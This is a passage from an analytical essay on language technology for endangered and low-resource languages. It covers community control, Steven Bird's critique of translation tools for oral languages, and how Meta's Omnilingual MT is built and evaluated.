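If a community's leaders refuse, members who want the technology may have to do without it. Mager and colleagues' survey suggests that this would be a real loss. A strong majority thought machine translation would benefit their language, and some looked forward to using it in hospitals and government offices. Seventeen of the 22 participants said their community placed no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders. One wrote, "No one has the right to restrict the spread of the language." The participants were volunteers, recruited online or through the researchers' contacts, so their views may not be typical. Still, developers have little reason to assume that a community either objects or agrees.

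A community could avoid much of this loss by refusing only particular uses, allowing everyday material and withholding the rest. Fifteen participants supported translating everyday talk and 14 supported translating medical and health information, while objections often concerned religious material, such as ceremonies and sacred songs.

There are also good reasons to give the community a say over what willing individuals contribute. Once a system can translate the language, outsiders can understand everyone who speaks it, including people who never agreed to take part. A community that refuses now can still agree later, but nobody can recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it.

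A community that is undecided about language models can record its oldest speakers now, keep control of the recordings and decide later. This works only if its members can access the recordings. A participant in a study by Mager and colleagues complained that academics and libraries held recordings that the participant's own people could not easily use.

Where many members of a community speak only their own language, refusing all work on a language model could cut them off from services they need. For example, a closed archive doesn't help a patient who needs to understand a doctor today. Leaders of such a community would need a much stronger reason to stop willing speakers from helping to build a model.

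## The case that language models do little for threatened languages

Supporters of wide coverage and supporters of community control disagree about who should build language technology, but most of them expect it to help. Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, doubts that the tools English already has, such as speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots, would do much for most small languages, even if the speakers owned them. He thinks most of these speakers already use another language for the jobs these tools do.

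Bird knows the opposing view well. The Australian Linguistic Society's *Confirmed Plenary Speakers* lists him as a past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for researchers in language technology. In his 2024 paper on natural language processing (NLP), *Must NLP be Extractive?*, he recounts thirty years of work on what technology could do for endangered languages.

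### A plan for a million words

Bird changed his mind in Arnhem Land, Aboriginal country in the far north of Australia. He arrived in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of transcribed speech in Kunwinjku, which has about 2,000 speakers, and then build the usual tools. He describes what happened in *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024), written with Dean Yibarbuk, a senior Arnhem Land elder who speaks 16 languages.

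Few people would record stories for Bird or help him transcribe them. Some didn't turn up, and others made polite excuses and gradually stopped taking part. He and his colleagues later ran six two-week workshops on language and technology, where people soon tired of transcribing but liked discussing words and their cultural significance. People wanted help passing on knowledge to children, young rangers and newcomers, and nobody ever asked for machine translation.

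This is one region's experience, but a report from Canada is similar. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, quotes a researcher named Kuhn, whose team had found little interest in machine translation between ancestral languages and English or French in any Indigenous community except the Inuit. Communities were more interested in tools for learning and using their languages.

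### Local languages and contact languages

Bird explains this lack of interest by noting that many small communities use a local language, mostly spoken, among themselves and what he calls a contact language with shops, clinics, schools and officials. The contact language is often a regional variety of a national language. In the Arnhem Land town of Gunbalanya, the local language is Kunwinjku and the contact language is Aboriginal English.

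Using Ethnologue's data, Bird and Yibarbuk count 490 "institutional" languages, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy, and almost 6,700 "oral" ones. The table lists some of the groups within each kind.

| Kind of language | Status | Number of languages | Median number of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | National | 99 | 6,260,290 |
| Institutional | Educational | 169 | 277,000 |
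| Oral, children learn it | Developing | 1,637 | 34,100 |
| Oral, children learn it | Vigorous | 1,963 | 12,900 |
| Oral, children learn it | Threatened | 1,641 | 2,800 |
| Oral, children do not learn it | Shifting | 438 | 1,500 |
| Oral, children do not learn it | Moribund | 356 | 250 |

Most developers place these languages on one scale, from few digital resources to many, and try to move each language up. Bird thinks they mistake a difference in function for a shortage of data. He would aim speech recognition and translation at the institutional languages, including their regional varieties, which existing systems often handle badly even in English. Somebody from Gunbalanya who calls an emergency line will probably speak Aboriginal English. On this argument, better recognition of Aboriginal English would help that caller more than a system for Kunwinjku.

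He has since extended the argument into what he calls a theory of linguistic diversity. In his abstract in *Fjölbreytt málsamfélög, máltækni og gervigreind* (2026), a University of Iceland lecture announcement, he opposes treating languages as objects "to be pushed up a cline from emerging to thriving".

### When translation is not the problem

In his 2022 paper, Bird uses the example of a tsunami warning to show how communities already get messages across. A machine translates the warning from French into English, since both are standard languages with plenty of data. Speakers of Aboriginal English understand it and put it in their own terms. People who also know Kunwinjku then pass it on in that language, and others carry it to speakers of neighbouring languages. Local people do most of the translating, and they can explain the message as they go.

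They may also notice when the message is wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Aboriginal people to stand apart from each other, though many lived in overcrowded houses. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense. Elders of the Yolŋu, another people of Arnhem Land, objected that the authorities had bypassed them and considered only the individual body, whereas the Yolŋu idea of the body includes family and clan. On the Indonesian island of Flores, villagers who followed standard tsunami advice to run to higher ground would have faced deadly landslides.

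Even a perfect translation would not have improved the bad advice, so officials needed to talk with the elders first. But once they had agreed on better advice, somebody still had to explain it to people with little English. Bird relies on multilingual neighbours for this. That is reasonable for a public warning, but less so for a patient seeing a doctor alone, who may have no interpreter or may not want a neighbour to hear.

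### How technology is supposed to save a language

Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, spells out reasoning that he thinks developers usually leave implicit: software helps linguists record and transcribe a language, the transcripts become dictionaries, lessons and apps, and people learn the language from these. He sees little evidence that 25 years of documentation have played a significant part in saving languages, and he asks how documentation could do so.

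He tests the chain against five conditions for keeping a language in use, taken from the linguists Lewis and Simons. People need purposes for using the language, a way to learn it, a reason to learn it, a favourable policy environment, and customs that reserve some uses for it so that the dominant language doesn't take over everywhere. Documentation helps with learning, and the funding for it suggests a favourable policy, but documentation doesn't supply purposes, reasons or customs.

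The need for reserved uses is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. If a chatbot in Kunwinjku does the same things as one in English, only less well, a bilingual teenager has little reason to choose it. Bird accepts that technology can create new uses for a language and attract learners, but he thinks it must let people do something they can't already do in the dominant language.

Technology also does not address the original causes of language loss. Australian governments denigrated Aboriginal languages, and children were punished for speaking them. At a government meeting on digital support for Indigenous languages, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man from Australia, said "you don't revive a language with an app". He wanted people to reconnect with each other and with their land.

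Bird also questions what developers are trying to save. Outsiders often want a pure form of the ancestral language, while speakers mix languages and create new ones. Speakers of Kriol, an Australian language whose words mostly resemble English ones, have kept many of the meanings of the older languages. Bird cites an Australian survey in which most people cared less about becoming proficient than about identity, wellbeing and connection with their culture. By that standard, a project could succeed without producing fluent speakers, although it would not keep the older language in everyday use.

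Bird (2025) makes his broadest criticism in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, where he argues that large AI companies are worsening three connected crises: damage to the environment, a loss of shared truth and meaning, and the loss of languages. He says that attention-grabbing content in dominant languages crowds out local ones, and that data centres intensify the mining and climate disasters that drive people from their land. He reports that the computational linguistics association's venues rejected earlier versions of the paper three times, with complaints including "Unempirical!", but that nobody contested its facts.

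The reviewers' criticism was reasonable, since the essay links these harms by citing other work and does not measure the effect on any language. The claim about crowding out is plausible, but it could equally support producing more content in small languages. The environmental argument concerns the total growth of AI, and leaving Kunwinjku out of a model would save very little electricity.

### Language as something people do together

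Bird draws a deeper objection from sociolinguists and linguistic anthropologists, that a language is a practice between people and so cannot be a data set. In his account, early language software treated language as a code, a set of words and grammatical rules, while today's systems treat it as data, long sequences from which a machine can learn patterns. The scholars he follows, such as Eades, Leonard and Hermes, look instead at what people do with language, including how they keep up relationships, and find that its meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom and where.

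Bird recounts asking a ranger, Stuart Guymala, to do "language work" with him in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people. He used the Kunwinjku verb *durkmiri* for "work", and the other rangers burst out laughing. The word refers to ceremonial labour, such as clearing the ceremony ground, and by extension to other physical effort, but not to sitting with a notebook and a cup of tea. A dictionary that translates *durkmiri* as "work" is roughly right, but it would not have prevented Bird's mistake.

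In another example, a woman in Switzerland wanted to learn traditional cooking from her grandmother in Nigeria. Her friend, an African scholar, thought a translation app would solve the problem. Bird asked him which of more than 20 dialects of Yorùbá the app would use, and how it would translate ingredients that have no English name and remarks that depend on shared family knowledge. It turned out that the woman already knew some Yorùbá, mixed it with her English and wanted to learn more. An app translating for her would have removed one reason to learn the language.

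Developers also assume that people want to read and write their language. Bird found that Kunwinjku's recent standard spelling had made some speakers less confident. They now knew that there was a correct way to write and that they hadn't learned it, so they risked shame by writing. *Diversity and Language Technology* (2023) argues more broadly that when developers transfer methods designed in an English-centred culture unchanged to other languages, the results fit poorly with how the speakers live.

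These examples show that a collection of text leaves out much of what speakers know, but tools built from it may still be useful, as dictionaries are despite leaving out much of the same knowledge. Bird goes further and says that no amount of processing words will lead a machine to meaning, but that objection would apply equally to English models, which people find useful. His better argument is specific to oral languages, in which little text exists, spelling varies and people rarely write down the most important kinds of talk.

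The argument is stronger for preservation. A model might go on producing good Kunwinjku long after families had stopped speaking it. It would be an unusually capable record of the language, but it would not have kept the language in use.

### What Bird would build instead

Bird wants software that helps people learn from each other without coming between them. His best example built on a custom in Kabulwarnamyo, where residents show visitors around so that the visitors stay safe and do not disturb sacred sites. Bird led eight people in turn past the same 18 places and recorded each one explaining in Kunwinjku what was there. The tours produced about 100 minutes of speech. People who had avoided his transcription sessions were eager to take part, and many liked that the tours involved no writing.

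The recordings make full sense only in the places they describe, and they leave gaps that a newcomer has to ask someone about. Bird sees this as an advantage. He imagines an app that would detect where a learner is, estimate how well the learner speaks and suggest suitable words. The recordings stay in the community.

Bird and Yibarbuk also describe a simple app for learning kinship terms, which newcomers need to address anyone politely. The first version required a portrait of each new acquaintance, and Bird felt too uncomfortable to ask for one. More than a year later, they switched to selfies of the newcomer with the other person, each with a short recording about what the two should call each other. People were happy to pose for these.

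Other proposals would give ordinary language technology a smaller role. In what Bird calls sparse transcription, a person or a program picks out the important words in a recording instead of transcribing all of it. Elders and learners discuss these words and add them to a dictionary. With each round, the program gets better at finding recordings on a given topic. Bird also proposes returning old archive recordings to communities, where people already share media on their phones.

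These tools suit the people who helped design them, but the evidence for them is also thin. The learner in both main examples was Bird, an adult newcomer. He reports that participants enjoyed the tours and that he learned from them, but not whether any local child learned more Kunwinjku. The method also takes years of living in one place, which makes it hard to repeat across thousands of languages. Bird accepts this and rejects the demand for solutions that scale, but most endangered languages have no researcher doing this kind of work.

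Bird is not asking communities to avoid AI either. In their keynote abstract for the Australian Linguistic Society, he and the Yolŋu elder Ian Gumbula look for answers between "blind acceptance and outright rejection".

### Speakers who do want the tools

But many speakers ask for the technology Bird considers unsuitable. Most of the activists, teachers and leaders surveyed by Mager and colleagues expected machine translation to benefit their language, and the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built its own speech recognition. Bird himself mentions the Inuit exception and the demand for language technology among speakers of Irish and Zulu. He also recognises that a dictionary app may matter to people as a sign that their language belongs in the digital world, and that a language's prestige affects whether people keep speaking it.

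The two sets of findings come from different communities, so they need not conflict, and neither justifies a general claim about what speakers of thousands of languages want. Bird's own commitment to self-determination implies that developers should ask each community what it wants, and should take a request for a translation system as seriously as a lack of interest in one.

Bird's account also depends on people speaking a contact language well. He notes that at least half of the world's people speak more than one language, but this figure does not measure how many elders in a particular village can describe their symptoms in English, and some members of a multilingual community may speak only one language.

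### Young people online

Another reply is that young people spend much of their time online, so they may use a language confined to the home and the land for less and less of their day. Bird gives this reply some support, saying that work to keep languages in use must consider the pressures on children, who usually take up new technology fastest.

However, young people's presence online supports the case for some tools more than others. A keyboard, or a way to share and search recordings of relatives, would let them use the language with people they know. Translation into English mainly helps outsiders understand them, and a general chatbot has to compete with its English version. Bird's point about reserved uses helps here, but reserving uses can also work against a language. If a language is reserved for hunting, ceremony and stories, it will need new uses when young people move to a city.

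### Small oral languages and languages of millions

Bird's account fits Kunwinjku much better than Amharic or Gujarati, which have tens of millions of speakers, many of whom want to read, study and deal with officials in their own language. Bird would not deny such languages the usual tools. He quotes Kuhn's remark that it is "ridiculous" to use one term for both Tamil, with 75 million speakers and a written tradition thousands of years old, and Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* compares languages like Amharic and Gujarati to Achilles chasing a tortoise with a head start, because the well-supported languages keep moving ahead while the others catch up.

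The harder cases are languages such as Irish, which are under pressure but have a standard written form, schools and public funding. Almost all Irish speakers also know English, so by Bird's argument about function they hardly need speech recognition in Irish, yet he accepts their wish for it. People may want to do more in a language even when they could manage in another, so whether they already have a contact language does not determine which tools they should get.

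A language can also move from one of the two kinds to the other. Of the languages that Bird and Yibarbuk class as oral, 1,637, or almost a quarter, are "developing", which in Ethnologue's scheme means that some speakers already read and write a standard form. Bird says that schooling, literacy and translation can bring a local language into wider use while it keeps its local functions. The way speakers use these developing languages today is a poor guide to which tools they will want in twenty years.

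## How a model learns a new language, and how well it works

Meta introduced Omnilingual MT, its translation system for 1,600 languages, on 17 March 2026, according to Slator's trade-press report *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation*. Alastruey and colleagues built the main version from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model tuned for eight widely spoken languages. They describe each step of adding the others and report how much translation quality varies between languages.

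### Finding text in the language

The system learns most of the smaller languages from the Bible. Translations exist in more than 2,000 languages, many are free to use, and the verses have the same numbers in all of them. A computer can therefore use the numbers to pair a verse in Mískito, a language of Nicaragua and Honduras, with the same verse in English. These pairs are called parallel text. However, the Bible covers few subjects, often in an old and formal style. Alastruey and colleagues think this may be acceptable when a model only has to understand a language, but they expect it to make the model's own writing unnatural.

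They also took web pages and PDF files in more than 2,000 languages from Common Crawl, with a limit of 50,000 documents per language. A program identifies each document's language, but it gives small languages lower confidence scores even when it is right. A single cut-off score would throw away good text in small languages or let in junk in large ones. The team therefore set a separate cut-off for each language by testing the program on Bible verses, whose language is known. Some mistakes remain; for example, text in an Arabic dialect may be labelled only "Arabic".

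Text written for the purpose is better but expensive. The team commissioned translations of about 2,200 sentences into 109 low-resource languages. Linguists planned the sentences to cover 61 grammatical features, such as ways to express politeness or location, because a collection this small could otherwise easily miss them. The translators also received notes on context, because the English word "you", for example, does not show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several.

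Translators could work from Spanish, Swahili, Indonesian and other large languages as well as English. The most fluent speakers of a small language are often older people who know their country's official language but not English. On a related project, contractors who worked only from English produced worse translations at a higher cost.

Alastruey and colleagues found that translation quality generally rises with the amount of parallel text, with noticeable changes at about 40,000 and 1 million sentence pairs. The lower figure is roughly the size of a Bible plus one other source. Of the 1,561 language varieties in their Bible test, 1,289 have between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs. So the Bible probably supplies a large share of the existing parallel text for most of the system's languages.

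### Cutting the text into pieces

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. Developers make the list by starting with very small units and repeatedly joining the two neighbours that most often occur together in a sample of text. Common English words end up as single pieces, while words from a language that hardly appears in the sample stay in fragments, and one letter of a rare script may take two or three pieces.

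This makes some languages more expensive to use, because AI companies usually charge by the piece. Suppose a sentence takes 20 pieces in English and its translation takes 60. At a dollar per million pieces, a million such sentences would cost $20 in English and $60 in the other language. A model that can take in 8,192 pieces at once would have room for 409 of the English sentences but only 136 of the translations. It would also write more slowly in the other language, because it produces one piece at a time.

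Llama's tokeniser split text using a list of 128,000 pieces. Alastruey and colleagues doubled the list, using text in about 1,500 languages, and changed the rule for splitting words to handle accent marks and rare scripts better. Across 212 languages, the average sentence fell from 80.7 pieces to 44.8, which cuts the processing it needs by almost half.

The change also improved translation. A model that has to build each word from fragments has more chances to get it wrong. ChrF++ scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters and words it shares with a human translation. In a trial with a small model, the larger list raised the average ChrF++ score from 35.9 to 38.7 for translation into English, and from 17.8 to 22.5 for translation out of English.

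### Further training and back-translation

The model then continues training in the same way as before, now on the new documents and the parallel text. Each document starts with the name of its language so that the model learns which language is which.

Many languages have some web text but few translations. Back-translation turns that text into training pairs. Suppose a team has a web page in Wolof, a language of Senegal, but no English version. An existing model translates the page into English, and the new model is then trained to turn this English back into the original Wolof. The English may be clumsy, but the new model learns to write Wolof from the original text. The method works only if the existing model can already translate Wolof fairly well.

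Some of the machine translations will be wrong, so the team discarded pairs whose two sides seemed to differ in meaning. For the languages with the least data, adding the filtered pairs in a trial raised the ChrF++ score from 20.0 to 24.3 for translation from English and from 38.2 to 41.3 for translation into English. These languages did best when back-translated text made up about 10 to 20 per cent of the training mix, while languages with more data kept improving up to 75 per cent, the highest share tested. Errors in the machine-translated text carry over into the next model, and there is less to correct them where genuine text is scarce.

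### Fine-tuning and looking up examples

Further training can make a model worse at following instructions, so the next step is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller, cleaner set of examples. Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned their model on requests paired with good answers and on human translations. Finally, they had the model produce many versions of each translation and trained it to prefer the versions with the highest automatic scores, which improved the results slightly.

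A developer who cares about one language can fine-tune the finished model on it or use retrieval. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds up to 80 existing translations of similar sentences to each request as examples. People can correct an example without retraining the model, and developers can use retrieval with a company's closed model.

The team compared these methods on 20 languages that the system handled badly, including Wolof, Mískito and Yucatec Maya. For this comparison, the team used BOUQuET, a test set that linguists wrote from scratch in eight languages and that is now available in 275. The table shows the average ChrF++ scores.

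| Version of the model | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 9.4 | 20.7 |
| Original Llama 3.1 with fine-tuning and retrieval | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Omnilingual MT | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| Omnilingual MT with fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Omnilingual MT with retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Omnilingual MT with both | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Fine-tuning helped the model write these languages, and retrieval helped it understand them. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the scores for translation into English, perhaps because the training data repeated the same English sentences, each time paired with a different language.

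Even with both methods, the original Llama did worse than Omnilingual MT without either. This supports the argument for a shared model that communities can adapt, although Omnilingual MT had the advantage of earlier training on text in these languages. Retrieval also needs a reasonable supply of examples. In a separate test, it added 2.3 points for language pairs with at least 30,000 examples in the database, but only 0.5 points for pairs with fewer.

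### How languages help and crowd each other

Cross-lingual transfer works because a model can represent the same meaning in similar ways across languages. Meta's researchers explicitly used this in a second, smaller version of Omnilingual MT, which has separate parts for reading and writing. The reading part began as a program that turns a sentence in any of 1,600 languages into a list of 1,024 numbers, and sentences that mean the same thing get similar lists. Anything the writing part learns to do with the list for an English sentence should therefore also work with the list for a Wolof sentence that means the same thing.

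Alastruey and colleagues tested this with a detector of abusive language that works from these lists. They trained one version on examples in only English and Spanish, then tested it on 30 languages. It did about as well as an older detector trained on examples in all 30, scoring 0.793 against 0.787. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores for individual languages ranged from 0.62 to 0.97, so transfer may work poorly for a particular language even when the average is good.

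A few languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs had surprisingly good translations, probably through transfer from a large language they closely resemble. Other languages did badly despite having more than a million pairs. The team suspects that some of these had poor or narrow data and that others use scripts the tokeniser handles badly.

This sharing can also do harm. All the languages depend on the same set of adjustable numbers, so a change that improves Finnish may make Quechua worse. Languages also compete for places in the tokeniser's list and for training time. This competition causes the curse of multilinguality, which is milder in larger models because they have more adjustable numbers for the languages to share.

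In one experiment, the team added text in 114 languages to the smaller version's training data. Scores improved for 105 of them, and the average gain across the 114 was 5.2 points, but the model's average across all its languages rose much less. The team took this as a sign of crowding, but the evidence is weak, because the overall average would rise less even if scores in the other languages stayed the same.

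The main version of Omnilingual MT can write over 1,000 languages, and the smaller version about 250. When translating from English into languages with a lot of data, both scored slightly lower on the BOUQuET benchmark than Meta's 200-language model from 2022. For languages with little data, both did better than the older model, and the main version did best. Adding many small languages may therefore make translation into large ones slightly worse, though differences in the systems' design and training data may also contribute.

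### The generation gap

Models understand small languages better than they write them. This difference, called the generation gap, appears at every level of data in the main version's ChrF++ scores on BOUQuET.

| Sentence pairs available for the language | Languages in the test | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 23 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 72 | 53.5 | 45.8 |
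| 40,000 to 1 million | 79 | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 48 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 53 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Scores for output in different languages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on things like word length. But the last figure in the table is so low that shared letters and names could account for much of it.

To translate from Wolof into English, a model has to recognise enough Wolof to work out the meaning, then write in a language it handles very well. It can miss a rare word or a verb ending and still get the gist. To translate into Wolof, it must produce every word and ending itself, and each mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. Similarities between related languages help a model understand them, but can also cause errors when it writes. All the models that Alastruey and colleagues tested sometimes answered in the wrong language.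 When asked for Egyptian Arabic, systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety.

Because of this gap, outsiders may be able to read what speakers of a small language write long before those speakers can rely on what a machine writes in their language. Communities that value not being understood by outsiders may therefore lose that privacy before they get the use of the technology they would welcome more.

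### What counts as understood

Meta counts 400-odd languages as understood "sufficiently well", about twice as many as before. The standard is an average score above 2.5 on a five-point scale of how well a translation keeps the meaning. This means roughly that the system conveys the core meaning of a sentence more often than not.

Alastruey and colleagues had human ratings for only a limited set of languages, and compared them with an automatic measure. They then had the system translate the Gospel of John into English from 1,560 language varieties, and used the automatic measure to estimate how people would have rated the translations. By this estimate, the main version passed for 440 languages, and Meta's 2022 model passed for 221.

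The new models brought some 200 more languages up to a passable level. At the stricter standard of 3.5, which the team calls "good", the new and old models all passed for about the same number of languages, roughly 130.

Even the passable figure may overstate how well the model would translate everyday text. The team kept the Gospel of John out of its own training data, but Llama had probably already been trained on the whole Bible, and about 30 per cent of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in it. A model that recognises a few names may be able to recall the English verse instead of translating it, which it could not do with new text such as a letter from a landlord.

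For the remaining languages, Meta claims only "non-trivial" translation, meaning output that is measurably closer to a correct translation than near-random text is. When translating out of English, rival systems met this standard for only 300 to 400 languages, while Meta's met it for about 1,200, which is a real technical advance. But a text can pass this test with broken grammar and half the message missing, and someone who relied on it could easily be misled. Alastruey and colleagues say they do not know how many languages have good enough output, because no automatic measure can judge grammar or naturalness in most of them.

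The paper is less careful when it describes the system as close to solving the "understanding" part of translation for the 1,600 languages. The paper also estimates that the system reliably conveys the core meaning for only 28 per cent of the varieties tested.

### What human judges found

In a smaller human evaluation, three raters scored each translation of 854 BOUQuET sentences, in 57 combinations of source and target language. The evaluation compared Meta's best system for each combination with the strongest of several openly available alternatives.

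| Direction of translation | Combinations | Meta | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between better-resourced languages | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| From better-resourced to low-resource | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| From low-resource to better-resourced | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Between low-resource languages | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

Meta's system had the higher average in 44 of the 57 combinations. The largest improvement was in translating into low-resource languages, where rivals often produced nothing meaningful. Alastruey and colleagues describe the overall change as a move from "useless" to "useful" for many combinations, and estimate that it goes about halfway to a really good score of 4. For three combinations, including Spanish into Tzotzil, a Maya language of Mexico, most translations from both systems got the lowest possible score.

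These ratings are the best evidence that Omnilingual MT works, but the averages somewhat overstate its quality. The team stopped rating several combinations early because more than 80 per cent of the first batch got the lowest score, and it left those combinations out of the results. The ratings also cover only 80 language varieties, about a twentieth of the advertised number. The team compared Meta's system only with open models of modest size, so the ratings do not show how it performs against the large commercial models that many people use.

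### Sending a text out and back

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026) did include a large company's commercial model in its test. Models translated 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. An AI judge compared the result with the original, starting from 100 points and taking off 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content. A score of 80 counted as a pass.

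Two of the eight chains included low-resource languages. The African chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. On these two chains, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 on average, while the next-best model scored only 43.7. Gemini passed on 59 per cent of the texts, and Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model also from Google, passed on 32 per cent. Several others passed on almost none. Many of the same models did well with large languages.

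The quality of service in a language depends heavily on which model a person uses. Gemini and Gemma both did better in the African chain than in the South American one. Gemini passed on 78.5 per cent of texts in the African chain and 40 per cent in the South American one, while Gemma passed on 60 per cent and 4 per cent. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably help.

Informal text was the hardest kind in the test. Across all models and chains, 31 per cent of slang and casual writing passed, compared with 53 per cent of texts overall. This matters for languages that people mostly speak at home, because most of what they would want translated is informal.

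The method is attractive because the judge compares two English texts and needs no Quechua, but this also means that nobody checks the Quechua. A model could write strange Quechua that it can still translate correctly, and the test would not detect the problem. Skorobogat and colleagues tried 60 deliberately awkward texts, full of idioms and ambiguous words, and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order. This shows that the ranking is stable, but not that a Quechua speaker would understand the output. A chain also tests several languages at once, so a failure in the South American chain might come from Quechua, from Guarani or from errors that built up along the way.

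The paper's main evidence that the test reflects real use is a correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The comparison covers six versions of three models and seven large languages, including Chinese and Spanish, so it lends little support to the scores for Guarani or Hausa.

Companies have also released stronger models since April, so these scores no longer show how well the best systems perform. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap for languages such as Amharic and Quechua, which have millions of speakers. But a better score on this test would be very weak evidence of how well models handle most of the 1,600 languages on Meta's list, which have far fewer speakers.

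### Why quality is hard to measure

To measure translation quality, researchers need text that the model has not seen and people who can judge its translations. Most languages lack both. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, found that fewer than 30 languages have a comprehensive set of tests that were not machine-translated. Translation tests cover more languages, but still too few for Omnilingual MT. For at least 1,200 of the roughly 1,700 language varieties in its three test collections, the only test text comes from the Bible.

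Fluent judges are scarce too. Alastruey and colleagues hired raters through outside companies and spot-checked about 10 per cent of the ratings themselves, using machine translation where they did not know the language. This check is nearly circular for languages that machines translate badly. The team also checked how well the raters agreed and sent back batches with too much disagreement. Agreement between raters is reassuring, but they may share a dialect or have misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

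Automatic measures are cheap, but they agree only moderately with human ratings. The best one the team tested, its own BLASER 3, had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most measures were weaker for low-resource languages. In one example, a Swedish sentence about cucumbers was translated into English as one about tomatoes. A human rater would mark this down heavily, but the automatic scores barely dropped because almost every other word was right. Many measures also gave good scores to good sentences in the wrong language, until the team combined them with a program that identifies languages. Such programs are least reliable for small languages.

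Companies often demonstrate multilingual ability with translated mathematics problems, but higher scores on these may show only that a model has got better at mathematics. Skorobogat and colleagues found that scores on one such test closely followed scores on a similar English test, and had almost no relation to how users rated the models' answers in other languages. The models usually understood the question, reasoned in English and failed at the mathematics.

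Issaka and colleagues tested whether translation scores can stand in for other tests of a model's ability in a language, comparing 14 models on translation and nine other sets of tests. Languages that a model translated well were usually also languages in which it answered questions well. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the median correlation was about 0.9 with the better measures of translation, but only 0.62 for questions about regional knowledge. One of the strongest results is less impressive than it looks, because its reading test takes passages from the same collection as the translation test.

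Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as an inexpensive first check, followed by tests of particular tasks. This is sensible for the roughly 200 languages that have good translation tests. Those tests can reveal which languages a model handles badly, but they cannot show that it is good enough for a task such as explaining a tenancy agreement.

### Speech

For a language that people rarely write, speech recognition may be more useful than text translation. Meta's speech recognition system, Omnilingual ASR, learned from recordings paired with transcripts, in much the same way as the translation system, and also drew heavily on the Bible. It can try to transcribe a new language using a few transcribed recordings, much as the translation system uses retrieved sentences.

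Researchers usually measure such systems by character error rate, the number of letters a transcript gets wrong, adds or leaves out, as a percentage of the letters in a correct transcript. The smallest model had an error rate of roughly 6 per cent for Dhivehi and 33 per cent for Eloyi. If errors fell at random, about three-quarters of five-letter words would be correct in Dhivehi, but only one in eight in Eloyi. Real errors tend to cluster, so more words would be correct, but an Eloyi transcript would still be hard to read. It might be good enough for finding a recording about a particular place or person. The rate is also calculated against one spelling, so a perfectly good transcript can score as wrong in a language without a settled spelling.

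Alastruey and colleagues suggest joining the two systems, so that one transcribes speech and the other translates the transcript. This would bring translation to people who do not write their language. But the translation system would work from a transcript with errors, and the speaker could not be asked to repeat a word. A spoken reply in the person's language would need a third system to read the translation aloud. Good results from testing transcription and translation separately would not show that the combined system works in a conversation.

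### How to tell whether a language is served

A convincing evaluation would start with specific uses chosen with the people who speak the language. Reading a relative's message, searching old recordings and filling in a government form require different abilities. Because models generate the language less well than they understand it, the evaluation would also need to test each direction of translation separately.

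The test text should be new and unpublished, and speakers should write or record at least part of it, including everyday talk. Several fluent speakers from different regions and generations should then rate the output without knowing which system produced it. They should judge whether it keeps the meaning, sounds natural, and is in their variety of the language.

Researchers should report serious errors separately, because an average can hide the rare mistake that matters most in medicine or an emergency. Alastruey and colleagues score a whole paragraph using the harmonic mean of its sentence ratings, which gives more weight to bad sentences. A paragraph with sentences rated 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. The harmonic mean is closer to the experience of a reader who gets two perfect sentences and one that makes no sense.

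Such a test can be small. If speakers find no serious errors in 300 representative sentences, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1 per cent. A community with a few dozen fluent speakers could do this if somebody paid them for their time. For thousands of languages, it would be far cheaper than building the model.

Besides rating sentences, evaluators should watch people use the system for the chosen task and compare the results with what those people do now, such as asking a bilingual neighbour or using a second language. A rough translation may greatly help someone who has no alternative but be useless to someone who reads English well. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they change the model, since an update can make it worse in any one language even while raising the average across 1,600.

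## Does language technology keep a language in use?

A translation system can keep improving even as fewer children learn the language each year. Developers usually report a system's accuracy, which does not show whether the system leads anyone to speak the language more.

### A record and a language in use

Kornai (2013), in *Digital Language Death*, distinguished languages that people use online from digital heritage languages, which have texts, recordings or dictionaries online but are not used there by native speakers to communicate. He trained a program on hand-picked examples to classify about 8,400 languages, some of them extinct or invented, using data such as the number of speakers, the size of the language's Wikipedia and whether a spellchecker existed. Kornai concluded that at most 5 per cent of languages were in real digital use or could still get there.

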